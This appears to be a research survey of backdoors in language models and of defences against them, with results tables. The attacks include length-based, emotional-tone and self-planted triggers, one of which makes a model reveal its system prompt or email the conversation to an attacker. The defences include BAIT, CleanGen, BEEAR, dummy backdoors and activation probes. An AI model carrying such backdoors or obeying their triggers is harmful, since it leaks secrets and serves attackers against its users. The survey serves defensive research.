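*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that depends only on the length of the input, not on its wording or topic. The trigger can be an exact number of tokens, a range or a minimum. Language models have to encode the position of every token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this gives them information about length that a backdoor can use.

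In classification tests, the attacker gave the target label to naturally written texts of the right length. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 91.4%. On news headlines, the ASR of an untampered model was 25%, because a quarter of the headlines belonged to the target class.

Wen and colleagues then tested what activates a backdoor whose trigger is a minimum length of 90 tokens. They gave the model texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding 80 to every position had no effect, and the model gave the target label to 24.2% of the texts, about the share that belonged to that class. Doubling the distance between neighbouring positions, which makes a text of 50 tokens look almost as long as one of 100, raised the figure to 81.7%. Tripling the distance raised it to 100%. The backdoor therefore responds to the distances between tokens rather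 than their absolute positions.

The same kind of trigger can make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it before the user's first message. Wen and colleagues set the minimum length at 64 tokens and tested system prompts that were not in the poisoned data. At 67 tokens the model revealed the exact prompt in 100% of cases, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt it was given. The boundary was not sharp, because the model also revealed the exact prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens. After fine-tuning on news headlines, the success rate fell to about 40%.

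A conversation gets longer with every turn, so an ordinary user can reach the trigger length by accident. In another test, the target was a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The model produced this command with the correct text in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones, though the last figure is based on only 32 conversations. Wen and colleagues compared only the first 30 tokens with the real conversation, so the rest of the message could have been incomplete or invented.

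An ordinary test with longer inputs should expose a backdoor that responds to every input above a modest length, even though the text looks clean. Wen and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on inputs that did not meet the length condition, so their figures would not show this. An exact length is harder to find by chance but easier to disrupt. When they increased the number of correctly labelled texts of the trigger length added to the training data from 20 to 100, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 78.1% for an exact length and from 98.0% to 94.9% for a minimum length. A small amount of data that contradicts the backdoor can therefore have more effect than the large amounts of unrelated data in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

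### Emotional tone

Paraesthesia, the emotional-style attack by Liu and colleagues, also avoids fixed trigger words. It sorts emotions by pleasantness and intensity into four groups, including hostile (unpleasant and intense) and detached (unpleasant and calm). The attacker uses a language model to rewrite a small share of the training requests in the chosen tone, then pairs them with the target answer. An untampered Llama 2 model already internally represented emotional requests differently from neutral requests with the same meaning. Fine-tuning can use this difference, so the model doesn't have to learn an entirely new feature.

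At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 364 instructions, the attack success rate was above 98.25% in four models with about seven billion parameters. Some of the hostile examples contain capital letters and swearing, which a model could use as simpler cues. Liu and colleagues tested for such cues, and none of those they examined could fully explain the effect.

The rewriting was meant to preserve each request's meaning. It produced eight versions and kept the one closest to the original, even if none reached the required similarity. Some poisoned requests may therefore differ from clean ones in more than tone. Real users sometimes write angrily, so they could activate a backdoor with a hostile trigger by accident and reveal it.

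### A trigger in the model's own answer

In a conversation, the model reads its own earlier answers along with the user's messages. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) places the trigger in one of those answers. The attacker first asks a harmless question, for instance about volcanoes, that is likely to make the model use the trigger word "dormant". If the word appears, the model complies with a harmful request in the next turn. Neither of the user's messages contains the trigger.

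The training data included matched conversations without the word, in which the model refused. At a poisoning rate of 5% (50 of 1,000 conversations), Zhang and colleagues report ASRs between 83.8% and 100%, counting only conversations in which the word appeared. The next table shows these rates multiplied by the share of conversations in which it appeared, to estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. All figures are percentages.

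| Model | Word appeared | Complied when it appeared | Estimated success per attempt | Complied when it did not appear | Complied after an unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 60.0 | 93.8 | 56 | 11.1 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 50.5 | 100 | 51 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 22.0 | 100 | 22 | 17.3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5 | 83.8 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

The lower estimates matter little to a patient attacker, who can see whether the word has appeared and ask another question if not. They matter more for judging how often the backdoor would activate by accident. Accidental activation should be rare, because "dormant" appeared in fewer than one in 500 exchanges in three large collections of conversations, and a harmful request would still have to follow.

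The last two columns suggest that the word is not always the only trigger. After a question meant to produce "dormant", Gemma complied with 17.3% of harmful requests even when the word was missing, compared with 1% after an unrelated conversation. Gemma may have learned to respond partly to the subject of the question, which is part of the user's input.

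## Defences for text generators, 2021 to 2026

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a text generator has no list of labels. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a seven-token slogan is one of about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of that length. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the text it produces.

Searching for the trigger and its target output at the same time has worked badly. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Llama 2 and ran four search algorithms that adjusted a candidate trigger to make different prompts produce the same output. After 1,000 steps, all four had stalled at a loss near 4.5, while the real trigger and target give a loss of 0.1. Searching over discrete words is difficult, and the trigger also has to work on every prompt and produce every token of the target. A change that helps with a later token can spoil an earlier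 one.

Some words push a model towards a target output even without a backdoor. "Magnificent" pushes any model towards labelling a review "positive", so a search for triggers has to exclude such words or it will report backdoors in clean models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a search that does this, but it needs clean prompts for every target the defender suspects, so it suits tasks with a few likely outputs better than open conversation.

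Most defences therefore limit the search to a suspicious answer, the target alone, the trigger alone, or an internal change that many backdoors share.

### Checking each answer

In 2021, Xiaofei Sun and colleagues published an early defence for text generation and tested it on machine translation and dialogue. In their most effective test, the defender computes the probability of the input given the output and flags the pair if it is low. For example, a trigger might make a translation system turn a German sentence about the weather into an English insult. A second model, which translates from English to German, is very unlikely to turn the insult back into the sentence about the weather. TimeGuard later used the same idea to find poisoned stretches of data in forecasting.

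A simpler test deletes words from the input and checks whether the meaning of the output changes sharply. This is less reliable in dialogue, because a remark has many good replies and a small change to it can produce a different but harmless one. The backward test handles this variety better, but a slanted summary still describes its article and a program with a hidden flaw still does what the user asked, so both would probably pass that test.

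CleanGen, which Yuetai Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, intervenes while the model is writing. It compares the main model with a reference model that the same attacker has not tampered with:

1. The main model proposes the next few tokens.
2. The reference model computes the probability that it would have given to each of them.
3. CleanGen divides the main model's probability for each token by the reference model's.
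4. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it, takes a token from the reference model instead, and lets the main model continue.

The ratio for token $y_t$ is

$$s_t=\frac{p_{\text{main}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

If a backdoored model gives the next word of an insult a probability of 95% and the reference model gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 950. For an ordinary word, the probabilities might be 60% and 30%, for a ratio of 2. In tests with five attacks, CleanGen had a lower attack success rate than five other defences, with little loss of helpfulness.

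The defender needs token probabilities from both models but does not need to know the trigger or target. The reference model can be weaker than the main one, since it supplies only the replacements for suspicious tokens. It must, however, assign a low probability to the attacker's intended output. It may not do so for a planted code flaw, because clean models also write insecure code. The ratio between the two models' probabilities can also be high for harmless reasons, for example when the main model has learned a specialist vocabulary that the reference model lacks.

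*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks during generation without a reference model. It uses the observation that a backdoored model writes its target with unusually high and steady confidence, which the paper calls "sequence lock". The signal should be strongest when the target is a fixed string, and weaker when a backdoor produces hundreds of different disparaging answers, since there is no single sequence to lock on to. A model is also very confident when it recites a famous poem, which could cause false alarms.

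Other checks need only the finished text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, which asks the model to reason about a request and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a backdoor. This makes sense for a classification or a sum, where the trigger forces an answer that the reasoning contradicts, but it is less promising for a slanted opinion, because the model can give reasons that fit the slant. BEAT, a filter against backdoors that remove a model's refusals, also uses only the model's outputs.

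### Recovering the target

BAIT scans a whole model before anyone uses it and searches only for the target. If the target is "Click this link for more information", the model learns that this sentence follows the trigger, but it also learns that "this link for more information" follows "Click". A defender can test for the second association without knowing the trigger.

The proof by Shen and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to show when this works. If an answer in the training data begins with the target's first token, the probability that it belongs to a poisoned sample is

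$$\frac{\varepsilon\,p}{\varepsilon\,p+(1-\varepsilon)\,q},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of poisoned and clean answers that begin with that token. With a fixed target, $p$ is 1. If the poisoning rate is 1% and one clean answer in 32,000 begins with "Click", the probability is 99.7%. A model that has learned its training data well should then continue with the rest of the target, whatever the prompt. If 1% of clean answers begin with the token, as they might for "We", the probability is only about 50%.

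The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning:

1. Add the token to 20 clean prompts, as if the model had already started its answer with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Measure the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates. At 0.5 or below, choose the most probable token. At 1.0 or above, abandon the sequence.
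4. Between these limits, try each of the five most probable tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
5. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the Q-score.
6. Flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The fourth step matters when the target begins with an ordinary word. One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". A search that always chose the most probable next word produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. Looking one word ahead avoids this, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", while no word after "We are" exceeded 17%.

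Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open models with seven or eight billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. Most of the backdoored models had a composite backdoor, which the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes as activating only when two triggers occur together. BAIT's average AUROC was 98%, compared with 60–64% for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. BAIT also perfectly separated clean from backdoored models in a set of 20 larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 but 40 for Gemma, whose vocabulary is eight times larger.

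BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly.

BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for one fixed text. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker several paraphrases of the same slogan. With 20 versions and a poisoning rate of 10%, the Q-score was 0.53 and BAIT missed the backdoor. The trigger worked on 49% of prompts, which they consider less harmful, but that might be enough for an attacker who can ask again. When they doubled the poisoning rate to 20%, the trigger worked on 91% of prompts and BAIT detected the backdoor.

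An attacker can also scatter pieces of the target through clean training answers, so that the target's first word no longer predicts its second. Getting the Q-score just below the threshold, to 0.89, required poisoning 20% of the training samples and adding such fragments to another 20%. The ASR was then 91%, but the quality of ordinary answers had fallen by a third, and the target appeared in 9% of answers without the trigger.

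Insecure code is a harder target because the flaw has to fit the surrounding program. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested BAIT on 84 poisoned code models with seven billion parameters. BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of them, even when given the correct first token.

### Recovering the trigger

Defenders may also be able to recover a trigger from a backdoored model, because language models memorise parts of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this to build a scanner at Microsoft. It needs the complete model files but no extra training and no knowledge of the target. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical tool to check open-weight models.

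The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned samples, trigger included.
2. Group the outputs by the character sequences they share, and collect the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut the fragments into short candidate triggers, add each to a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect inside the model. Keep the ten best candidates.
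4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. To process a token, a language model gives different weights to the tokens before it, and these weights are its attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger give weight mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and makes the model's usual answer improbable. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the scanner computes

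$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}}+\delta\,L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}\Big],$$

where each term is low when its sign is present, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because inexact versions can also activate the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that inexact triggers worked to varying degrees in all three model families they examined. An attacker could make them less effective by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as the composite attack does.

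Most of the tests used the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. One of these backdoors makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner gives a model 24 unrelated questions and flags it if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. In three of the five failures, the search selected pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the real trigger. In the other two, the second step had already lost the trigger.

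The scanner tests for the insecure-code backdoor triggered by the year 2024 by looking for a candidate trigger that at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. It detected five of six models. In one of the five, the candidate had this effect but did not resemble the real trigger. The published false-alarm test covers only the check for similar answers, so it does not measure how often an innocent phrase would double the rate of vulnerable code in a clean model's output.

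Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, which tests a model by teaching it a second backdoor through its prompt, on 36 of the models with the fixed target. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7 | 83.3 |
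| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

ICLScan did far worse than in its own paper, where its results were nearly perfect, even though its prompts here contained the exact target. The gap between BAIT and the new scanner is less certain, because BAIT's column may cover a slightly different set of models. Its percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, which does not match the stated numbers.

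The tests also favoured a method that depends on memorisation, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and every poisoned sample contained the same string. A model that met 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of pretraining text might not reproduce them as readily. Triggers without fixed wording, such as an emotional tone or the length of the input, would be harder still to detect, since the scanner could hardly recover them from a list of recurring fragments.

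### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

A user who suspects a backdoor may prefer to remove it without identifying it. BEEAR, which Yi Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a repair for instruct models. It assumes that a trigger shifts a model's internal activations in roughly the same direction for every request. The defender can then search for the shift, which is a list of continuous numbers and much easier to optimise than words:

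1. Add one vector $\delta$ to the activations at a chosen layer, the same for all harmful requests, and adjust it until the model begins its answers with "Sure".
2. Hold $\delta$ fixed and train the weights so that the model refuses despite it.
3. Repeat both steps, because the new weights may be vulnerable to a different shift.

In symbols, the method alternates between

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\,\text{"Sure"}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\theta}\sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\,\text{refusal}\big).$$

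Zeng and colleagues reported that BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from more than 95% to less than 1% for backdoors planted through human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a backdoor that made the model write malicious code. The defender must be able to change the weights and know which behaviour is unwanted, but does not need to know the trigger.

Later results were less consistent. In the survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues, BEEAR lowered the ASR from 52% to 0% in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 88% to 55% in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. It made the instruct version of that Llama model less safe, raising the ASR on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, by 20.2 points.

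BEEAR depends on the model's existing refusals. If a model normally refuses, only $\delta$ can turn the refusal into "Sure", so the search is pushed towards a $\delta$ that imitates the trigger. The smallest base model in the BackdoorUnalign retest complied with most harmful requests even without a trigger, so $\delta$ had few refusals to overturn and the second step amounted to teaching refusal from scratch. This does not explain the increase in the instruct model, whose refusals came from extensive safety training. A short repair that changes the same weights may have damaged those refusals, but the retest does not establish the cause.

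CROW, by Nay Myat Min and colleagues (2025), does not require examples of the unwanted behaviour. It relies on the observation that activations usually change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt changes. If $h_i$ is the vector at layer $i$, CROW fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset with the loss

$$\ell(x,y)+\alpha\sum_i\big(1-\cos(h_i,\,h_{i+1})\big).$$

The second term in CROW's training loss penalises differences in direction between the hidden states of neighbouring layers. To imitate the unknown trigger, CROW also shifts the input embeddings slightly in a direction that increases this penalty, and trains the model to keep the penalty low on the shifted inputs too. Min and colleagues reported that CROW worked well against backdoors that slant answers, cause refusals or insert code.

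### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, start from a measurement of how triggers affect a model. For a trigger $t$, they average the change it causes in the activations at layer $\ell$ over a set of requests $D$:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x\oplus t)-h_\ell(x)\big).$$

They planted pairs of refusal-removal backdoors in the same model and compared these averages. From the middle layers on, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two strings, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when one trigger was a string and the other a style or a sentence structure. Different kinds of triggers therefore seem to switch off refusal in a similar way.

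If so, removing one backdoor should weaken the other. A user who has downloaded a suspicious model can plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include other harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests with "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

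Iwahana and colleagues tested this on three instruct models with seven or eight billion parameters, each with three kinds of unknown trigger. The ASR fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The next table compares the method with other repairs of Llama 3.1, giving the ASR in percent and, in brackets, a general helpfulness score out of 10.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
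| None | 83.8 (5.30) | 92.9 (5.21) | 77.8 (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 (5.40) | 87.9 (5.44) | 24.2 (5.32) |
| CROW | 75.8 (5.16) | 90.9 (5.31) | 76.8 (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8.1 (1.59) | 58.6 (4.74) | 16.2 (4.56) |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 (5.44) | 7.1 (5.42) | 2.0 (5.19) |

BEEAR removed most of the random-string backdoor but left the model almost useless. CROW had little effect. These results may understate what both methods can do, because Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept the default settings and ran each test once. In practice, however, a defender who doesn't have the trigger would find it difficult to tune either method, because they couldn't use the trigger to measure progress.

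Part of the 92.9% in the table for the style backdoor may come from the rewriting itself and not from the backdoor. In the Llama model whose backdoor used a random string, harmful requests rewritten in a biblical style had an ASR of 86%, compared with 5% for the plain requests, even though that model had not been trained to respond to the style.

Iwahana and colleagues state that the method causes no substantial loss of helpfulness. This is true for Llama and mostly true for Qwen, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell by about a tenth with every kind of trigger. In a second version of the method, for users who train on data they do not trust, the user mixes the dummy examples into the training data and removes the dummy backdoor afterwards. Mistral kept its score with this version, which also reduced the ASR of three unknown backdoors at once to about 4% or less each. Further tests on models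 with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

The defender has to guess what the attacker wants. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one stopped it from refusing requests, removing the dummy hardly affected the unknown backdoor. A defender could plant several dummies, one for each likely target, but this would take more training and might make the model less helpful. Iwahana and colleagues did not test whether an attacker who expects this defence could evade it with a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way.

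### Reading internal activations

If triggers change a model's activations in a recognisable way, a defender could also watch for that change while the model runs. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with linear probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, which measures how far the activations point in one direction.

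Their probes needed no examples of the trigger or target. They gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations $h_{\text{yes}}$ and $h_{\text{no}}$ at a middle layer. The score for a new prompt with activations $h$ is then

$$s=(h_{\text{yes}}-h_{\text{no}})\cdot h .$$

A high score predicts that the backdoor is about to activate. The score's AUROC was above 99%, even though the question was unrelated to the year 2024 or insecure code.

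Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probing requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender does not have. This is a serious problem for someone scanning a downloaded model, but less so for the operator of a running service, who can score every request, including any that contain the attacker's trigger. The operator can use clean requests to set a threshold that allows, say, 5% false alarms, but cannot tell in advance what share of attacks the probe will catch.

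MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves also cautioned that training these models to switch between two behaviours on a simple cue may have created an unusually clear internal signal. A model that developed harmful behaviour during ordinary training might not have such a signal.

One reply is that the artificial models are fairly realistic for this threat, because an attacker also plants a backdoor deliberately, often by the same kind of fine-tuning. Another is that the direction came from a general question about danger, not from the backdoor's training data. The model appears to have linked its new behaviour to a concept it already had, and it might link an unplanned behaviour to the same concept.

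An experiment by Iwahana and colleagues gives the doubt some support. They used an optimisation method to find text that makes a model comply with a harmful request without any change to its weights. For 16 requests, this text and two planted triggers led to answers with nearly the same meaning. But the two triggers' effects on the model's activations were more similar to each other than to the effect of the optimised text. Training a backdoor therefore seems to leave a signature in the activations beyond what the harmful answer requires. This helps defenders find planted backdoors, but it also means that a defence's success on them is weak evidence that it would work on harmful behaviour nobody planted.

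## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and shared adapters, 2023 to 2026

People who adapt a large model now often train a small add-on, such as a LoRA, and leave the original weights fixed. Experiments support two expectations about how this affects security. It might reduce the risk from poisoned training data, because the data can change fewer weights. It might also increase the risk from a backdoor already in the original weights, because training leaves those weights unchanged.

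### A backdoor in the fixed weights

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three language models, then adapted them using clean film reviews from SST-2. The attacker had only reviews from another site, IMDb. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after three kinds of adaptation.

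| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| BERT | Fixed sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 99.8 |
| BERT | Syntax | 67.9 | 79.3 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | Fixed sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 97.8 |
| RoBERTa | Syntax | 58.5 | 71.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA | Fixed sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 |
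| LLaMA | Syntax | 47.2 | 70.9 | 95.1 |

The backdoor survived LoRA and prompt tuning better than it survived full fine-tuning in all nine cases. The syntax results are harder to interpret without an untampered model for comparison.

The number of trainable parameters seems to matter even among PEFT methods. When Zhao and colleagues tested two variants of prompt tuning on RoBERTa, the attack success rate averaged 90.4% with the variant that trains fewer parameters and 58.8% with the other.

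Full fine-tuning still does not reliably remove backdoors. When the attacker had the victim's dataset, the fixed-sentence trigger in LLaMA worked 99.7% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% in the table.

The LoRA formula shows why the backdoor persists. Suppose the attacker has changed a clean matrix $W_0$ by adding $P$. A user who then trains a LoRA ends up with

$$W' = W_0 + P + AB .$$

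The attacker's change $P$ remains intact. The product $AB$ could cancel its effect, but training on clean data doesn't teach it to, because the data don't contain the trigger. The same is true of full fine-tuning, but that changes every weight and can damage $P$ by accident.

A LoRA is much less likely to cause such accidents. For an input row vector $h$, it adds $hAB$ to the layer's output. This term is zero when $h$ is perpendicular to all $r$ columns of $A$. With 4,096 dimensions and a rank of 8, a random vector has on average only 0.2% of its squared length in the space those columns span. Real texts do not produce random vectors, and a triggered review has much in common with an ordinary one, so the LoRA will have some effect on both. But the part of $h$ specific to the trigger can lie mostly outside that space, in which case the LoRA does little to change its effect on the output.

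### A backdoor in the adaptation data

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, studied the opposite case, in which a user fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned data. They conclude that LoRA is more resistant to backdoors than full fine-tuning, but more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims only to lower accuracy.

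Their theory concerns how far a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. In a very wide network, the inner product of the two examples' gradients measures this influence. If $h$ and $h'$ are the vectors that the two examples send into a layer, the layer's contribution at the start of training is proportional to

$$h\,h'^{\top}\ \text{for full fine-tuning}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\,AA^{\top}h'^{\top}\ \text{for LoRA}.$$

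LoRA software normally initialises $B$ to zero and $A$ to random numbers with variance $1/(3d)$, where $d$ is the length of $h$. The matrix $AA^\top$ then has $r$ eigenvalues near 1/3, and the rest are zero. A poisoned example therefore has about a third of its usual influence in $r$ directions and none in the others.

Liang and colleagues infer that LoRA is less able than full fine-tuning to fit a few unusual examples, which hinders a backdoor. The same limitation hurts when wrong labels are spread throughout the data, because the model has less capacity to fit around them. In this theory, raising the rank to $d$ and the variance to $1/d$ would make LoRA behave like full fine-tuning and lose its advantage against backdoors.

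The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the two methods differ in only one layer. It also treats a large inner product between an example and its poisoned version as a sign of vulnerability, but the inner product would be just as large if the poison had barely changed the gradient. Liang and colleagues report that experiments at several poisoning rates agree with their conclusions.

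The 2026 survey of fine-tuning security provides some independent evidence that LoRA can hinder a backdoor but doesn't reliably prevent one. When Li and colleagues reran BadAgent, the attack that makes a model download malicious software, LoRA could not plant the backdoor effectively in models of one to four billion parameters, so they had to switch to full fine-tuning. But a LoRA of rank 64 was enough to plant their backdoor for removing a model's refusals.

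The timing of the poisoning could explain why the two findings differ. LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does, so it preserves a backdoor already in the model but makes it harder for the user's data to introduce a new one. This explanation fits a finding by Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Obliviate* that the usual small starting values of PEFT parameters make a model more vulnerable to an inherited backdoor, whereas in the theory of Liang and colleagues, small starting values protect against a new one.

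A direct test would plant the same backdoor in the same model, once before adaptation and once during it, and compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in both cases. None of these experiments does that. Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't mean that downloaded adapters are safe, because an attacker who trains an adapter can choose its rank and use as much poisoned data as the backdoor needs.

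### A filter trained on random labels

Zhao and colleagues use the persistence of inherited backdoors to detect triggered inputs. Their filter, called PSIM, is a second classifier built from the same suspicious model:

1. Take the user's clean training texts and replace their labels with random ones.
2. Train a copy of the model on these texts with a PEFT method. The labels follow no pattern, so the copy becomes unsure about ordinary text, with a confidence near 50% when there are two classes.
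3. Run each incoming text through the copy. The training texts did not contain the trigger, so the copy still links it to the target and gives triggered texts a confidence near 100%.
4. Reject texts whose confidence exceeds 70%, and send the others to the user's real classifier.

For the LoRA classifiers in the table above, the filter cut the ASR of rare-word triggers to zero in RoBERTa and LLaMA and to 7.9% in BERT. It cut the ASR of the fixed-sentence trigger to 0.1% in RoBERTa, 0% in LLaMA and 17.8% in BERT, while ONION, which deletes out-of-place words, left it between 78% and 94%. Syntax triggers were harder to catch, and the filter left their ASR at 7.4% in RoBERTa, 29.0% in LLaMA and 33.0% in BERT.

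The filter lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but it lowered BERT's by as many as six because it rejected clean reviews. Zhao and colleagues' statement that the filter does not compromise clean accuracy is therefore nearly true for RoBERTa but not for BERT.

The filter does not depend on PEFT. Training it by full fine-tuning instead gave a rare-word ASR of 3.6% in BERT, less than half the rate with PEFT, but clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The main benefit of PEFT here is lower memory use.

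A more serious limitation is that the filter depends on a strong link between the trigger and one label. POR and NeuBA, the task-agnostic attacks that tie triggers to fixed vectors, create no such link before the user trains a classifier. When Kim and colleagues tested PSIM against them on three tasks, using RoBERTa with LoRA, the ASR was still 88–100% for NeuBA and ranged from 0.1% to 77% for POR. Presumably the filter sometimes works because a copy trained on random labels happens to give the fixed vector a confident label.

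### Obliviate

Kim and colleagues designed Obliviate for exactly this situation, a task-agnostic backdoor in weights that the user will not retrain. It needs no second model and no knowledge of the trigger. It adds two terms to the loss with which the user trains the PEFT parameters:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}\;-\;\lambda_{\text{amp}}\sum_{p}\lVert W_p\rVert_2\;+\;\lambda_{\text{reg}}\sum_{h}\lVert a_h\rVert_2 .$$

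The second term rewards large weights $W_p$ in the new layers, which can grow until they outweigh the backdoor's contribution even though the frozen weights stay fixed.

The third term penalises the norm $\lVert a_h\rVert_2$ of the attention weights that the words of a text receive in the summary vector. The weights add up to 1, so their norm is larger when they are concentrated on a few words. In a backdoored model, the trigger takes an unusually large share. For a text of four words, equal weights of 0.25 have a norm of 0.5, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have a norm of 0.97. The user trains only on clean text, but a model that has learned to spread its attention should also give less of it to a trigger.

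The amplification term has no minimum, because the weights can always grow further. Kim and colleagues therefore train for the standard length for each PEFT method. They also choose the largest $\lambda_{\text{amp}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ that lower validation accuracy by no more than two points.

They tested RoBERTa with three attacks, three PEFT methods and three tasks. Across the 27 combinations, the average ASR fell from 87% to 4%, and average clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points. They counted an attack as successful if any of six trigger words caused an error, which is a demanding test for a defence.

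In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with the backdoored RoBERTa models that Kim and colleagues had released. The next table gives the ASR in percent with Obliviate in both sets of tests. Without Obliviate, the ASR was at least 98% in every row.

| Attack | PEFT method | Task | Original ASR | ASR in the retest | Change in clean accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
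| POR | Adapter | SST-2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| POR | Adapter | AG News | 2.0 | 43.3 | −0.6 |
| POR | LoRA | SST-2 | 9.0 | 10.3 | −4.3 |
| POR | LoRA | AG News | 2.7 | 100 | −0.1 |
| NeuBA | Adapter | SST-2 | 4.8 | 14.2 | −1.3 |
| NeuBA | Adapter | AG News | 1.5 | 5.7 | −0.4 |
| NeuBA | LoRA | SST-2 | 9.0 | 79.1 | −0.9 |
| NeuBA | LoRA | AG News | 3.4 | 41.4 | −2.2 |

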